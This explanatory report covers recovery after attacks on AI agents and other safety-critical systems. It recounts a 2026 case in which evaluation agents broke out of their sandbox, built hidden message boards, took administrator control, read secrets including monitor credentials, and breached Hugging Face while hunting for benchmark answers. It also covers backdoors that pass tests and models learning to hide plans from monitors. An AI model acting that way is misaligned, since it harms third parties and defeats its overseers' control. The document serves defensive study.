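| Night 3 | 18,000 | 33% | 20,000 | 38,000 |
| Night 6 | 9,000 | 67% | 40,000 | 49,000 |
| Night 8 | 3,000 | 89% | 53,333 | 56,333 |

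The firm should restore the copy from night 0 rather than one from the middle of the period, because each extra night back costs 3,000 dollars and removes about 6,700 dollars of risk. If restoring the attack cost less than 27,000 dollars, the newest copy would be the better choice.

Better evidence about the date of the attack can change which copy is cheapest. Suppose a login from an unknown address on day 7 means there is a 70% chance that the attack happened that day, with the other 30% spread evenly over the other eight days. The copy from night 6 is now the cheapest, at 22,500 dollars. It still has a 22.5% chance of containing the attack, so a cautious partner might refuse it even though it costs the least.

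The firm can get a lower expected cost than any row in the table by restoring the copy from night 0 and putting the later work back after someone has read it. If reading costs 600 dollars for each day of changes and the reader has a 10% chance of missing the attack, the expected cost is 5,400 dollars for reading plus 6,000 dollars for the risk of a missed attack, or 11,400 dollars. This works for scripts and documents because people can read them.

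None of this is possible if the clean copy is gone. A firm that keeps only seven nightly copies would have nothing older than night 2, which carries a 22% risk. It should also keep some weekly and monthly copies, since attacks can go unnoticed for longer than nine days. One of the agent incidents mentioned earlier took 72 days to detect.

### When the model or its memory may be poisoned

A file that was already poisoned when the firm stored it will still match its hash. Whether a stored copy is clean therefore depends on when the poisoning occurred, which may have been long before anyone saw its effects.

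| What may be poisoned | Date to establish | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's memory | When the agent first read the malicious material | Memory from before that date, or an empty one |
| Document index | When the first suspect document arrived | An index rebuilt from checked documents |
| Training data | When the first altered example arrived | The data collected before then, plus later examples that pass a check |
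| Model weights | When training first used the altered data | The last weights trained without it |

Suppose the drone company trains its own model to judge landing sites and retrains it every month on a growing set of photographs. An attacker adds altered photographs to the set in February, and the company discovers this in August. Rolling back to the July version doesn't help, because every version since February has learned from the altered photographs. The January weights are clean, but they lack everything the model has learned since. Until a retrained version is ready, the company can fly to its surveyed landing sites without the model.

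Memory has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Some agents summarise their old notes to save space, so a false note from Monday may survive in a summary written on Thursday. Deleting the original note leaves the summary in place, and a search for the note's wording may miss it. Discarding everything added to memory after the agent first read the malicious email is safer.

The Coalition for Secure AI advises operators to recreate or retrain the model from a trusted baseline, test it for robustness and bias, and check it against performance and fairness thresholds before it returns to full service. These tests would reveal clumsy poisoning or damage done by the retraining. Passing them is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, which the Coalition defines as hidden functionality that activates only under specific conditions. A model with a backdoor can pass every test that doesn't include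 the trigger, so knowing where the training data came from is better protection.

### The recovery practice of October 2026

The seventh of the ten federal practices covers recovery. According to the National Law Review, operators should rebuild from verified copies of the model weights, the harness (the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls), the container images (packaged copies of the environment in which it runs) and the tool settings. Tool settings are easy to forget, but if the attack changed one so that the agent could send mail without the ten-minute hold, restoring the weights would not bring back the hold.

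Operators should also patch or report every vulnerability that the agent exploited. Before the restart, they should check that the monitors, logs, shutdown controls, permission limits and list of outside addresses the agent may contact all work. The accounting firm can test these controls by having the agent try to send a harmless message to a forbidden address. The mail server should block the message, the log should record the attempt, an alert should reach the person on call, and that person should be able to stop the agent.

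The operator then checks that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the record of what the agent did (its trajectory). The operator then documents the decision to restart and the risk it accepts, and writes an incident report. The Vanguard USA adds that organisations should resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk.

The practice also calls for "training-safe recovery" when an incident happens during a model's training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the actions that earned a reward more likely. Suppose an agent breaks out of its test environment, finds the answers to its task and earns a high score. If the developer resumes training with that score included, the model becomes more likely to break out again. The developer can avoid this by returning to weights saved before the incident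 and discarding the runs that involved the break-out.

Recovery procedures also shouldn't make future misconduct harder to detect. Penalising the model whenever a monitor catches it could teach it to avoid the monitor instead of the behaviour, for instance by no longer mentioning its plan in its recorded reasoning. The developer can protect against this by keeping at least one monitor whose findings never affect the reward.

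The accounting firm doesn't train models, but its agent may save notes about what worked. If a note records a way around the mail hold, the restarted agent would learn it, so the firm should check for such notes.

### Why one clean replay proves little

A replay can test either the controls or the model. To test the controls, the firm feeds them the recorded actions and checks whether they stop the files from being forwarded. A simple rule on the mail server gives the same result every time, so one run is enough for that recording. To test the model, the firm gives the restored agent the malicious email again and watches what it does. The agent's behaviour varies from run to run, and a monitor's verdict may also vary if the monitor is itself a language model.

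If the agent still follows the hidden instruction in 5% of runs, a single replay will look clean 95% of the time. By the formula used for trial groups, the firm needs $n$ clean runs such that

$$0.95^n \le 0.05$$

which gives 59. At a minute each, that takes about an hour. The table shows how often a faulty fix would pass.

| Clean runs required | Agent fails in 20% of runs | Agent fails in 5% of runs | Agent fails in 1% of runs |
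|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 1% | 36% | 82% |
| 59 | under 0.1% | 5% | 55% |

Passing 59 runs without a failure is good evidence that the failure rate is below 5%, but the rate could still be 1%. At that rate, an attacker who can send a hundred emails has a 63% chance that at least one works. The mail hold should therefore stay on after the agent passes.

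The runs must also be independent. If the firm sets the model to always give the same output, 59 runs provide no more evidence than one. The agent should start each run with the same restored memory, or it may remember the test. The firm must choose the number of runs beforehand. A team that restarts the count after each failure will eventually get 59 clean runs in a row, even if it has fixed nothing. After a failure, the team should find the cause and change something before it starts a new series.

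Some runs should also use new wordings or place the instruction in an attachment. The firm should run the tests on an isolated copy with a dummy mail server, because the agent may still misbehave.

### Three staged attacks on a small factory

NIST has tested recovery on physical machinery in a laboratory in Rockville, Maryland, where a conveyor sorts parts and a robot assembles them into blocks. *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (Powell, Pease and colleagues, 2026) describes three simulated attacks on this machinery. The guide, SP 1800-41, is a draft that NIST opened for comment from 21 May to 8 July 2026.

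| Attack | Effect | How the team restored operations |
|---|---|---|
| An operator unknowingly loads an infected file from a USB stick | The control screen shows a hostile message, and operators can't start or stop the line from it | Installed a spare screen, loaded its program from a checked backup and restarted the line under observation |
| An intruder uses a stolen password to copy production records | Data leaves the factory, but production continues | Created a new account, rebuilt the database server from a backup and blocked database traffic from leaving |
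| An intruder uses a stolen password to change which product the conveyor makes | Rejected parts pile up on the floor and output falls | Reset the controller, reloaded its program from a protected copy and added a password |

In the first scenario, the team stopped the line but left all the computers on, which preserves evidence in their memory. The team restarted the line during the forensic work but kept the factory disconnected from the office network until the suspect workstations had clean software. In the second scenario, a cloud duplicate of the records system took over, so there was little to restore.

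The third case is the most useful for autonomous systems, because the machine followed its software exactly. The factory ran unattended for 16 hours a day, and during those hours the intruder selected a product whose parts nobody had loaded. The operator found the mess, corrected the setting and restarted the line. The same thing happened the next day, and management reprimanded the operator for repeated mistakes. A different operator restarted the line on the third day.

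An engineer then saw in the records that somebody had been changing the setting between shifts. The team set an alarm for unexpected connections to the controller and kept two people on watch. When the alarm sounded, they isolated the machines from the network and kept production running with the local controls. They later traced the changes to an employee's account whose password the intruder had stolen.

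The team had good reason to reload the program, since it couldn't otherwise be sure that the program was intact. The reload required an outage of about four hours. The intruder had never altered the program, though, so a clean copy would have accepted the same command, just as a clean autopilot would follow the same false signals. Disabling the account, adding the controller password and planning to require a second proof of identity for remote access did more to prevent another attack.

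The scenarios leave out some of the hardest parts of recovery. Powell and colleagues assume the organisation already has a plan and the system's owner has approved the response. They say teams should document emergency changes in advance, but don't demonstrate the procedure. The intruder starts with network access, so the exercise doesn't test whether anyone would have noticed the break-in. Logs date each attack closely enough to avoid the nine-day problem described above. No scenario involves restoring a model or an agent's memory.

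The scenarios also follow a written story, so they illustrate a procedure but don't measure how well a real team would carry it out. Eleven companies supplied products or expertise, and the researchers designed the scenarios to include as many of them as feasible. The laboratory is too small to confirm Powell and colleagues' claim that the solutions work regardless of a factory's size.

### What to check before signing

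The person who signs needs evidence that each step is complete. The right-hand column lists signs that the restart is premature.

| Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| A timeline that shows how and when the attacker got in | The explanation is "operator error", with nothing to support it |
| The baseline's date and the reason to believe it is clean | Staff chose the newest copy because it loses the least work |
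| A failed login for every old credential | Nobody is sure the list of credentials is complete |
| A test in which the new controls stop the recorded attack | Staff tested only examples they wrote themselves |
| The number of replays planned, completed and failed | There was one replay, or the count began again after a failure |
| A live test of the monitors and the stop control | Monitoring will be back "next week" |
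| Limits for each stage and the name of the person watching | Everything restarts at once to clear a backlog |

The statement of remaining risk should be specific enough that evidence could prove it wrong. For the accounting firm it might read: "The agent may still follow hidden instructions in up to 5% of cases. The mail hold stays on, and we will review this on 1 March." A partner should sign it, because the employee who watches the agent can't accept the risk of another breach on the clients' behalf. At the drone company, the supervisor can approve a test flight over a field, but a director should approve the return to the city.

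If the original symptom comes back after the restart, staff should treat it as the same attack until they can show otherwise. The operators in the third scenario restarted the line three times, and the plant hit by Triton ran for about two months between its shutdowns. Each restart looked reasonable to the people who ordered it. The drone company could therefore adopt a rule to ground the aircraft after a second unexplained drift within a month.

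## A case from detection to restart: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and they went looking for the answers. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company, so for OpenAI this was a control incident. Hugging Face saw an intrusion by an unknown outsider and had to respond to it as one.

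### Hugging Face's response

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the intrusion began at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, when a Hugging Face server returned internal data that included credentials. The agents first ran commands there at 16:07. They gained administrator control of several internal clusters at 22:43, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, in which the IT firm noze summarises Hugging Face's reconstruction. The last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access.

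Hugging Face therefore needed less than 58 hours to detect and cut off the agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, gives the time of detection only as "earlier this week". If that means Monday at the earliest, detection took at least 43 hours and containment at most 14.

The agents needed more than 11 hours to get from the first leak to running commands, and 18 to reach administrator control. That is long enough for a person on call to act, even though the company describes the attack as moving at machine speed. According to noze, several security tools picked up signs of the attack, but nobody raised their priority or connected them while it was under way. About two-thirds of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions took place on the Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

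Hugging Face's first classification was correct but incomplete. The company recognised an autonomous agent system, said it didn't know which model was behind it, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its staff closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The only customer content the agents had reached was five datasets of solutions to security challenges.

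All this protected Hugging Face, but it couldn't stop the agents at their source. OpenAI still had ExploitGym runs going six days later.

### The responders' tools

Hugging Face used language models to detect and investigate the attack. One system sorted security alerts and flagged the compromise. Analysis agents then worked through a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline and list the credentials the attacker had touched. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

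The investigators first tried commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. They switched to running GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model tested and ready before an incident. This seems right, because a commercial model also refused one of the repair tasks in SecRespond.

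Decoding the agents' traffic helped greatly in containing the attack. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found once they could decode the traffic. A company that relied on the plain search alone would have left the rest of the stolen credentials working.

Much of the evidence came from outside Hugging Face's systems. The agents had used a compromised machine at another provider as their base, and the responders retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while stopping the intrusion, according to extracts from the company's timeline that skybrian reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Without those logs, the responders could probably have reconstructed much less of the attack.

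### What OpenAI noticed before 19 July

OpenAI dates its detection to 19 July, but its staff had seen parts of the problem much earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. Agents had built the board on Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Junior staff should be able to stop a single evaluation on suspicion alone, because doing so does little harm and is reversible, and in this case responders already had evidence of what the agents were doing.

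The agents then overloaded Artifactory, which failed late on 4 July. The next day responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and opened a security incident. OpenAI writes that incident response leaders still didn't understand what the message board meant, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

After Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted it on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies held matching evidence. Hugging Face's investigation found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server, although OpenAI doesn't say when. If they had compared such details on 17 July, OpenAI might have found its agents two days before its own alarm went off.

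That alarm came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, after unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory. Responders classified the activity as unexpected model behaviour in an evaluation and saw no link to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, which is how OpenAI learned that both companies were investigating the same incident.

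### Which step took longest

| Step | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face detects and cuts off the agents | 11 July, 04:38 | 13 July, before 14:14 | Under 58 hours |
| Hugging Face tells the public | 13 July | 16 July | 3 days |
| OpenAI's tool raises the alarm | 11 July, 04:38 | 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| OpenAI begins stopping the runs | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
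| OpenAI makes the link and informs Hugging Face | 19 July, 12:03 | 20 July | 12 to 36 hours |
| OpenAI tells the public | 20 July | 21 July | 1 day |
| OpenAI shuts down the last related model | 19 July | 29 July | 10 days |

Counting from the alert of 27 June, detection was quick, but OpenAI took 22 days to decide to stop the evaluation. If 19 July is counted as the first alarm instead, detection took up 97% of the time between the first leak at Hugging Face and when OpenAI began stopping the runs. The June date fits the evidence better, because the responders had already identified the evaluation, the server and the message board that month. They lacked a rule requiring them to stop the evaluation. An earlier stop might not have prevented the attack, since later runs could have found another way out, but it would have come two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face.

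The agents also did harm during the five and a half hours on 19 July. By 14:43 they had read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage, including credentials for sensors belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. They solved the assigned task at 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs.

In the first hours of 20 July, the responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. They blocked ExploitGym from running, cut most of the research environment's network access and later removed Artifactory from it. Finding every copy of the model took much longer. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that all work with that family of models had stopped, but staff found another version still in light use and shut it down on 29 July. An operator's list of agents and credentials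 should therefore include every stored version of a model and where it runs.

### Late detection and late notification

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, so notification caused almost none of the delay. The case of Australia's Medicare portal, which gives people access to the public health insurance scheme, is harder to interpret. An OpenAI agent accessed the portal on 18 June, and the company reported this to the Australian government on 10 September, an 84-day gap that TechRadar's contributor criticises.

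The 84 days between the access and the report include both the delay in detecting the access and the delay in reporting it. Two hypothetical discovery dates show how much the split could vary. If OpenAI discovered the access on 1 September while going through old records, detection took 75 days and notification nine. If an employee noticed it on 25 June, detection took seven days and notification 77. The actual date of discovery is needed to determine how long each delay lasted.

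The remedies also differ. Better monitoring shortens the first delay, but it doesn't help if nobody knows who should call a foreign government or who may approve the call. Legal reporting deadlines often start when an organisation becomes aware of an incident, so a company that detects one very late may still report it on time. Whether or not the report is on time, the affected organisation has lost 84 days in which it could have replaced exposed credentials and checked its own records, unless it noticed the intrusion itself.

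### Where the accounts differ

The accounts agree on the main events, but OpenAI changed its description of the model responsible. On 21 July it named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August it wrote that most of the activity came from an internal research prototype it had never intended to release.

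The reported number of agents also grew. Hugging Face had described a single agent system running across many short-lived environments. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that about 700 agents attacked the company and about 1,200 exchanged messages, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The sources also differ by a day on when the companies first made contact. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists it under 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI, while the technical report gives 17 July.

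The two companies supplied most of the evidence about their own responses. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Redwood Research, the investigation covered the period from 26 June to 13 July, which includes the agents' behaviour during the attack but not the alarm of 19 July. OpenAI itself hired the outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, who checked its key findings.

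The companies' accounts are still useful, partly because they include embarrassing details. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's own report that the company missed several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, "with the benefit of hindsight". That phrase is generous to OpenAI in the case of the June alert, because the responders understood much of what was happening at the time.

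People also disagree about how to treat the incident legally. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The security expert Bruce Schneier asks why the authorities aren't charging OpenAI under US computer crime law. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), he compares the incident to the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet.

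### The restart of 7 July

Before OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, it rebuilt its Artifactory server, removed a login that many agents shared, blocked the requests agents had used to take control, and reported the flaw to the server's developer. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, no more than about a day later, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server.

OpenAI had repaired one weakness in the server but had not dealt with the agents' search for ways around their limits. The agents found another flaw and set up a new message board. The repair would have passed a test that replayed the old attack, because the old route was closed.

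The model may also have been part of the problem. OpenAI writes that it had trained these agents while the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. According to Willison, training of a "highly persistent" experimental model, apparently the same one, began on 11 June. If training rewarded the agents for using those routes, rebuilding the server could not remove what they had learned. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that this training caused the second escape.

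An earlier OpenAI case went better. During limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. The assessment of success is OpenAI's own, but the order of steps makes sense because the new tests covered the behaviour as well as the route the model took.

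### The August pause and the September incident

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused the use of its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume, as its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) explains. The post also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold.

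OpenAI gave a second reason for this pause, an upcoming model called Astra, so the length of the pause doesn't show how long the company needed to recover from the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI had said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level, at which its own rules call for stricter safeguards.

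During the pause, OpenAI changed how it responds to alarms. If its new monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the staff on call on 27 June would have had to stop the run if the monitor had rated the activity that serious. On 19 July, the run would have stopped by 12:33, about two hours before the agents had read the 956 secrets.

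OpenAI also claims that the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company tested this on an attack it had already studied closely, so the result probably overstates how well the system will detect something new. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers.

On 28 August, 39 days after it had linked the attack to its agents, OpenAI restarted the large run with new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. Two days before the restart, its technical report still described a tool for halting evaluations across the company as under development. Responders could already end individual experiments, but the federal practices published seven weeks later recommend testing stop controls before a restart.

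A new incident occurred on 20 September, 23 days after the restart, and OpenAI responded with a wider pause. It isn't clear whether that pause has ended.

The dates alone are weak evidence that the August restart was premature. The September incident may have involved work unrelated to the restarted run, and closer monitoring should be expected to find more incidents. The case against the July restart is much stronger, because the same kind of evaluation went wrong again on the same server within about a day. Judging the August restart would require knowing which run was involved in September, whether the new requirements applied to it, and how many minutes passed before somebody stopped it.

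## How other safety-critical fields respond

OpenAI decided for itself when to restart its largest training run in August 2026. An airline can't decide for itself when to resume flights once a regulator has grounded its aircraft, and the operator of a nuclear reactor may also need official approval to restart. Aviation and nuclear power have long had rules on who classifies an event, what condition the machine should go to, who may order an urgent change, what the human operator does and who permits the restart. The parcel company and the accounting firm can copy some of these rules, and some from factories, carmakers and medical-device manufacturers. Other rules depend on conditions that AI systems don't meet.

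### Aviation

When something goes wrong in flight, the manufacturer and the regulator work out whether other aircraft of that type are in danger. If they are, the regulator issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally publishes a proposal first and invites comments. When the danger is imminent, it can skip this step and send an emergency directive straight to registered owners and operators, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*. An emergency directive binds only those who receive it, so the FAA then publishes an identical rule that binds everyone, as its *Emergency Airworthiness Directives* explains.

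On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 on a JetBlue flight pitched down without being commanded to. Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need, and alerted airlines on 28 November. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive late that day, FLYER (2025) reports. The FAA (2026) sent a matching directive, also dated 28 November, to all known US owners and operators. The European order required airlines to replace or modify the affected flight-control computers before the first flight after 23:59 UTC on 29 November. Around 6,000 aircraft were affected, according to ch-aviation (2025).

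EASA (2026) traces the problem to a software update, so the fix on newer aircraft was to restore the previous version. Older aircraft apparently needed different hardware. Airbus estimated about three hours of work per aircraft, according to AeroMorning. An airline could fly an affected aircraft up to three times without passengers to reach a workshop.

The order came 29 days after the incident and gave airlines about one day to comply. Aviation regulators act fast once they understand a danger, but the other A320s kept carrying passengers during those 29 days. The drone company couldn't keep its drones flying for a month after an unexplained loss of control, because they have no pilot on board to correct the next one.

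An older version needs less testing than a new fix because airlines have already flown it. But Airbus had designed the withdrawn version as an improvement, which airlines lost in the rollback. Outside experts couldn't check the explanation in time. Two days after the order, Ladkin (2025) wrote in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* that the order still puzzled him, partly because its wording seemed to describe replacing hardware. In 2026, EASA held a public consultation and then replaced the emergency directive with one that clarifies the requirements and allows other ways to meet them. The consultation served as the review that a company should carry out after any emergency change.

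During flight, licensed pilots are the fallback. They can switch off the autopilot and land at the nearest suitable airport, although the simulator study found that false navigation data can mislead them too. On the ground, the safe state is to stay parked, and the regulator sets the conditions for flying again. After an engine broke off an MD-11 during take-off in 2025, the FAA banned the type from flying until operators had completed an inspection and repairs that it approved (Airways, 2025).

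Europe's aviation rules on cyberattacks, known as Part-IS, began to apply to some organisations in October 2025 and to the rest in February 2026. They cover airlines, airports, aircraft manufacturers and air traffic services, among others. Each organisation must be able to detect and contain an incident that could affect safety, and to bring the affected systems to a safe state within a recovery time it has set beforehand. This recovery time is similar to the time budget described earlier, except that the organisation chooses it. A company could meet a recovery time of one hour and still lose a drone in 60 seconds, so it should base the recovery time on the time to harm.

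### Accident investigators for cyber incidents

Aviation also separates investigators from regulators. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to order them. The board can demand records. Nobody can use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so companies have less reason to withhold information.

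*Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021), a study for Harvard's Belfer Center, examined whether computer security could adopt this model. It draws on a four-month workshop with more than 70 experts, according to Shostack's *Lesson-learning workstream*. The conclusions are the three researchers' own, not a consensus of the participants.

Researchers have found that independent and reliable investigations are rare in cybersecurity. One reason is that most attacks leave nothing as visible as a crash site, so an investigation board would first have to discover that an incident had happened. A crashed parcel drone would attract investigators without any new law, but the theft of client files by email from an accounting firm would not.

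A board also needs legal powers. The US government set up a Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order, but it had no authority to investigate a company that didn't want to cooperate. The study therefore advises the board to start with the failures of federal agencies. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members while they were reviewing Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies. A board established by Congress would have been harder to stop.

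The METR investigation of the Hugging Face attack had similar limits, and it didn't cover how OpenAI responded to the alarm of 19 July. An investigator with a legal right to the records could have examined that response too.

Aviation also learns from near misses. NASA runs a confidential system for pilots to report their own mistakes. Knake and his colleagues ask whether computer security could copy the way this system hides who reported what, and what would happen if the incident later became public. Companies may also fear that a reported near miss will turn out to be a real intrusion they hadn't recognised. The alert that OpenAI's staff handled on 27 June is the kind of event such a system would be meant to collect. But few companies run agents like those, so readers could probably guess who sent the report.

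### Nuclear power

In 2016, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published *Computer Security Incident Response Planning at Nuclear Facilities*, which offers an example of a severity scale because countries had not agreed on one. The scale sorts incidents by their effect, whatever method the attacker used.

| Category | What has happened |
|---|---|
| V | A nuclear safety event, theft of radioactive material, or sabotage with significant physical damage |
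| IV | A safety system or emergency procedure has come into use, or the site has lost a protective function |
| III | Signs of an attacker on internal systems, or of somebody scouting them |
| II | An attack elsewhere that could also work here |
| I | Discovery of a weakness that could affect safety or security |
| 0 | Normal operation |

Category II would suit AI systems well. If another firm's agent has followed hidden instructions in an email, and both firms use the same model, the accounting firm can raise its own alert level before anything happens to it.

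The guidance also links the scale to the security levels the site has already assigned to its computers. An incident on a level 1 system, which is vital to the site, may reach category V, while one on a level 3, 4 or 5 system should not exceed category III. A responder who knows which computer the attacker has reached can look up the worst likely outcome and revise it if the investigation finds more. The drone company could put its autopilots on level 1 and its parcel-tracking website on level 5. The list would take an afternoon to write and would let responders set priorities in the first minute of an incident, which none of the three classification schemes for AI incidents can do.

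The first of the analysts' six tasks is to find out how the incident could affect safety and what would put the site in a safe condition, and the last is to identify the attacker. For a reactor, the safe condition is shutdown, but immediately afterwards the fuel still gives off heat at about 6% of full power, so the cooling has to keep running. The IAEA therefore tells operators to restore the function, which may not require the original computer. If an attack disables the electronic locks, for example, a guard at the door is enough until somebody repairs them.

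Even after a system is working again, staff may have to recertify it before restart to show that it is free of the compromise and protected against the same attack. A site's licence can require this. The regulator may also have to approve new security measures first. After an attack on one site, the regulator and the country's technical experts check whether other sites have the same problem.

All this assumes trained people in a control room. Designers of some new reactors want to run them unattended for a set period, or from another location. *Cyber Attack and Defense Use Cases for Autonomous and Remote Operations* (Spirito, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), written for Idaho National Laboratory, works through possible attacks on such designs. In its fictional plant, software replaces the operators. The software classifies sensor data, predicts what the reactor will do, chooses a strategy and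 sends the commands.

In one scenario, an attacker who wants to cut off the electricity falsifies the data from the system that positions the control rods, and the software shuts the reactor down unnecessarily. This is a much larger version of the drone company's problem with the cheap transmitter. In another, the attacker alters the algorithms that choose the strategy. Nobody would then trust any part of the plant until engineers had worked out which algorithms were intact, which Spirito and colleagues expect would take a long time. They also list the supplier's quarterly strategy update as a target. These scenarios are thought experiments, so they aren't evidence of how likely such attacks are.

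### Industrial control and the Ukrainian grid

Shutting down an electricity grid causes the harm its operators are trying to prevent. On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian distribution companies and opened circuit breakers at their substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The attackers also wiped computers and ruined the devices that connected the control rooms to some substations, so that staff couldn't close the breakers remotely.

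Technicians drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. But the companies worked without their normal automation for at least two months, and a US government alert of 25 February 2016 described them as still running under constrained operations. A recovery plan therefore needs one figure for the time to restore service and another for the time to restore normal operations.

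The Ukrainian companies could do this because the breakers still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them. If the accounting firm's agent normally handles the 400 emails a day and a person needs two minutes for each, doing its work by hand would take more than 13 hours a day. A firm of twelve could probably spare two people for a week, but would struggle to do so for two months in tax season. The drone company can't fly 30 aircraft by hand, so its fallback is a few rented vans.

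*A Cyber Incident Response and Recovery Framework to Support Operators of ICS*, by Staves, Anderson and colleagues at Lancaster University, compares 31 standards and guidelines used in industrial control to see how well official guidance prepares operators for such events. The table gives the approximate share that covered each topic.

| Topic | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| Reporting an incident | 88% |
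| Recovery | 81% |
| Eradicating the cause | 72% |
| Containment | 69% |
| Lessons learnt | 66% |
| Having enough staff and equipment during the incident | 34% |
| Collecting and handling evidence | 31% |
| Finding the root cause | 31% |

About twice as many documents tell operators to learn lessons as explain how to find the cause. A plant that follows guidance without that explanation may recover correctly but restart with the weakness still in place, as the plant hit by Triton did. Few documents cover staff and equipment, which also matters because the Ukrainian recovery depended on having enough people to send out. The counts understate the coverage of a few documents that belong to a series, because the missing topic is covered elsewhere in the series. Staves and colleagues then interviewed British operators and regulators and built a framework that operators can use to assess their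 own plans and find the guidance they lack.

They also mention a design by other researchers for a second controller, with no network connection, that takes over the machinery when the main one is attacked. This applies the Simplex idea to a factory and gives the owner a fallback that doesn't need a technician at every valve.

Except in heavily regulated industries such as nuclear power, a plant's owner usually decides when to restart. The staff in NIST's laboratory factory likewise restarted their line without asking anyone outside.

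### Road vehicles

Two United Nations regulations cover cyberattacks on cars, and the European Union has applied both to all new vehicles since July 2024. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to watch for attacks on their vehicles, respond to them, and report at least once a year to the authority that approved the vehicle. Regulation 156 covers software updates. If an update fails, the vehicle must return to the earlier version or go to a safe state. The manufacturer needs the authority's approval for an update only if it affects something the authority had approved.

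In the United States, manufacturers instead certify their own vehicles and must tell the national regulator about a safety defect within five working days of finding it. In July 2015, after two researchers had taken control of a moving Jeep over the internet, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles and offered owners the fix on a USB stick. The attack route through the mobile phone network had been closed a day earlier, without owners having to do anything. Like that closure, the accounting firm's hold on its mail server protects a system that nobody has repaired yet.

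Carmakers can now send many fixes wirelessly. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add warnings and checks to its driver-assistance system, and most owners didn't have to visit a workshop. Four months later the regulator began to investigate whether the update had worked, because crashes had continued. Remote recalls get fixes installed faster, but they don't ensure that the fixes work. They could also spread a faulty file as quickly as CrowdStrike's system did.

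The usual safe state for a driverless car is stopped at the side of the road. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Staying in its lane would have done less harm than pulling over to reach the target condition described earlier. Cruise later changed the software of 950 cars so that they would remain still after such a crash.

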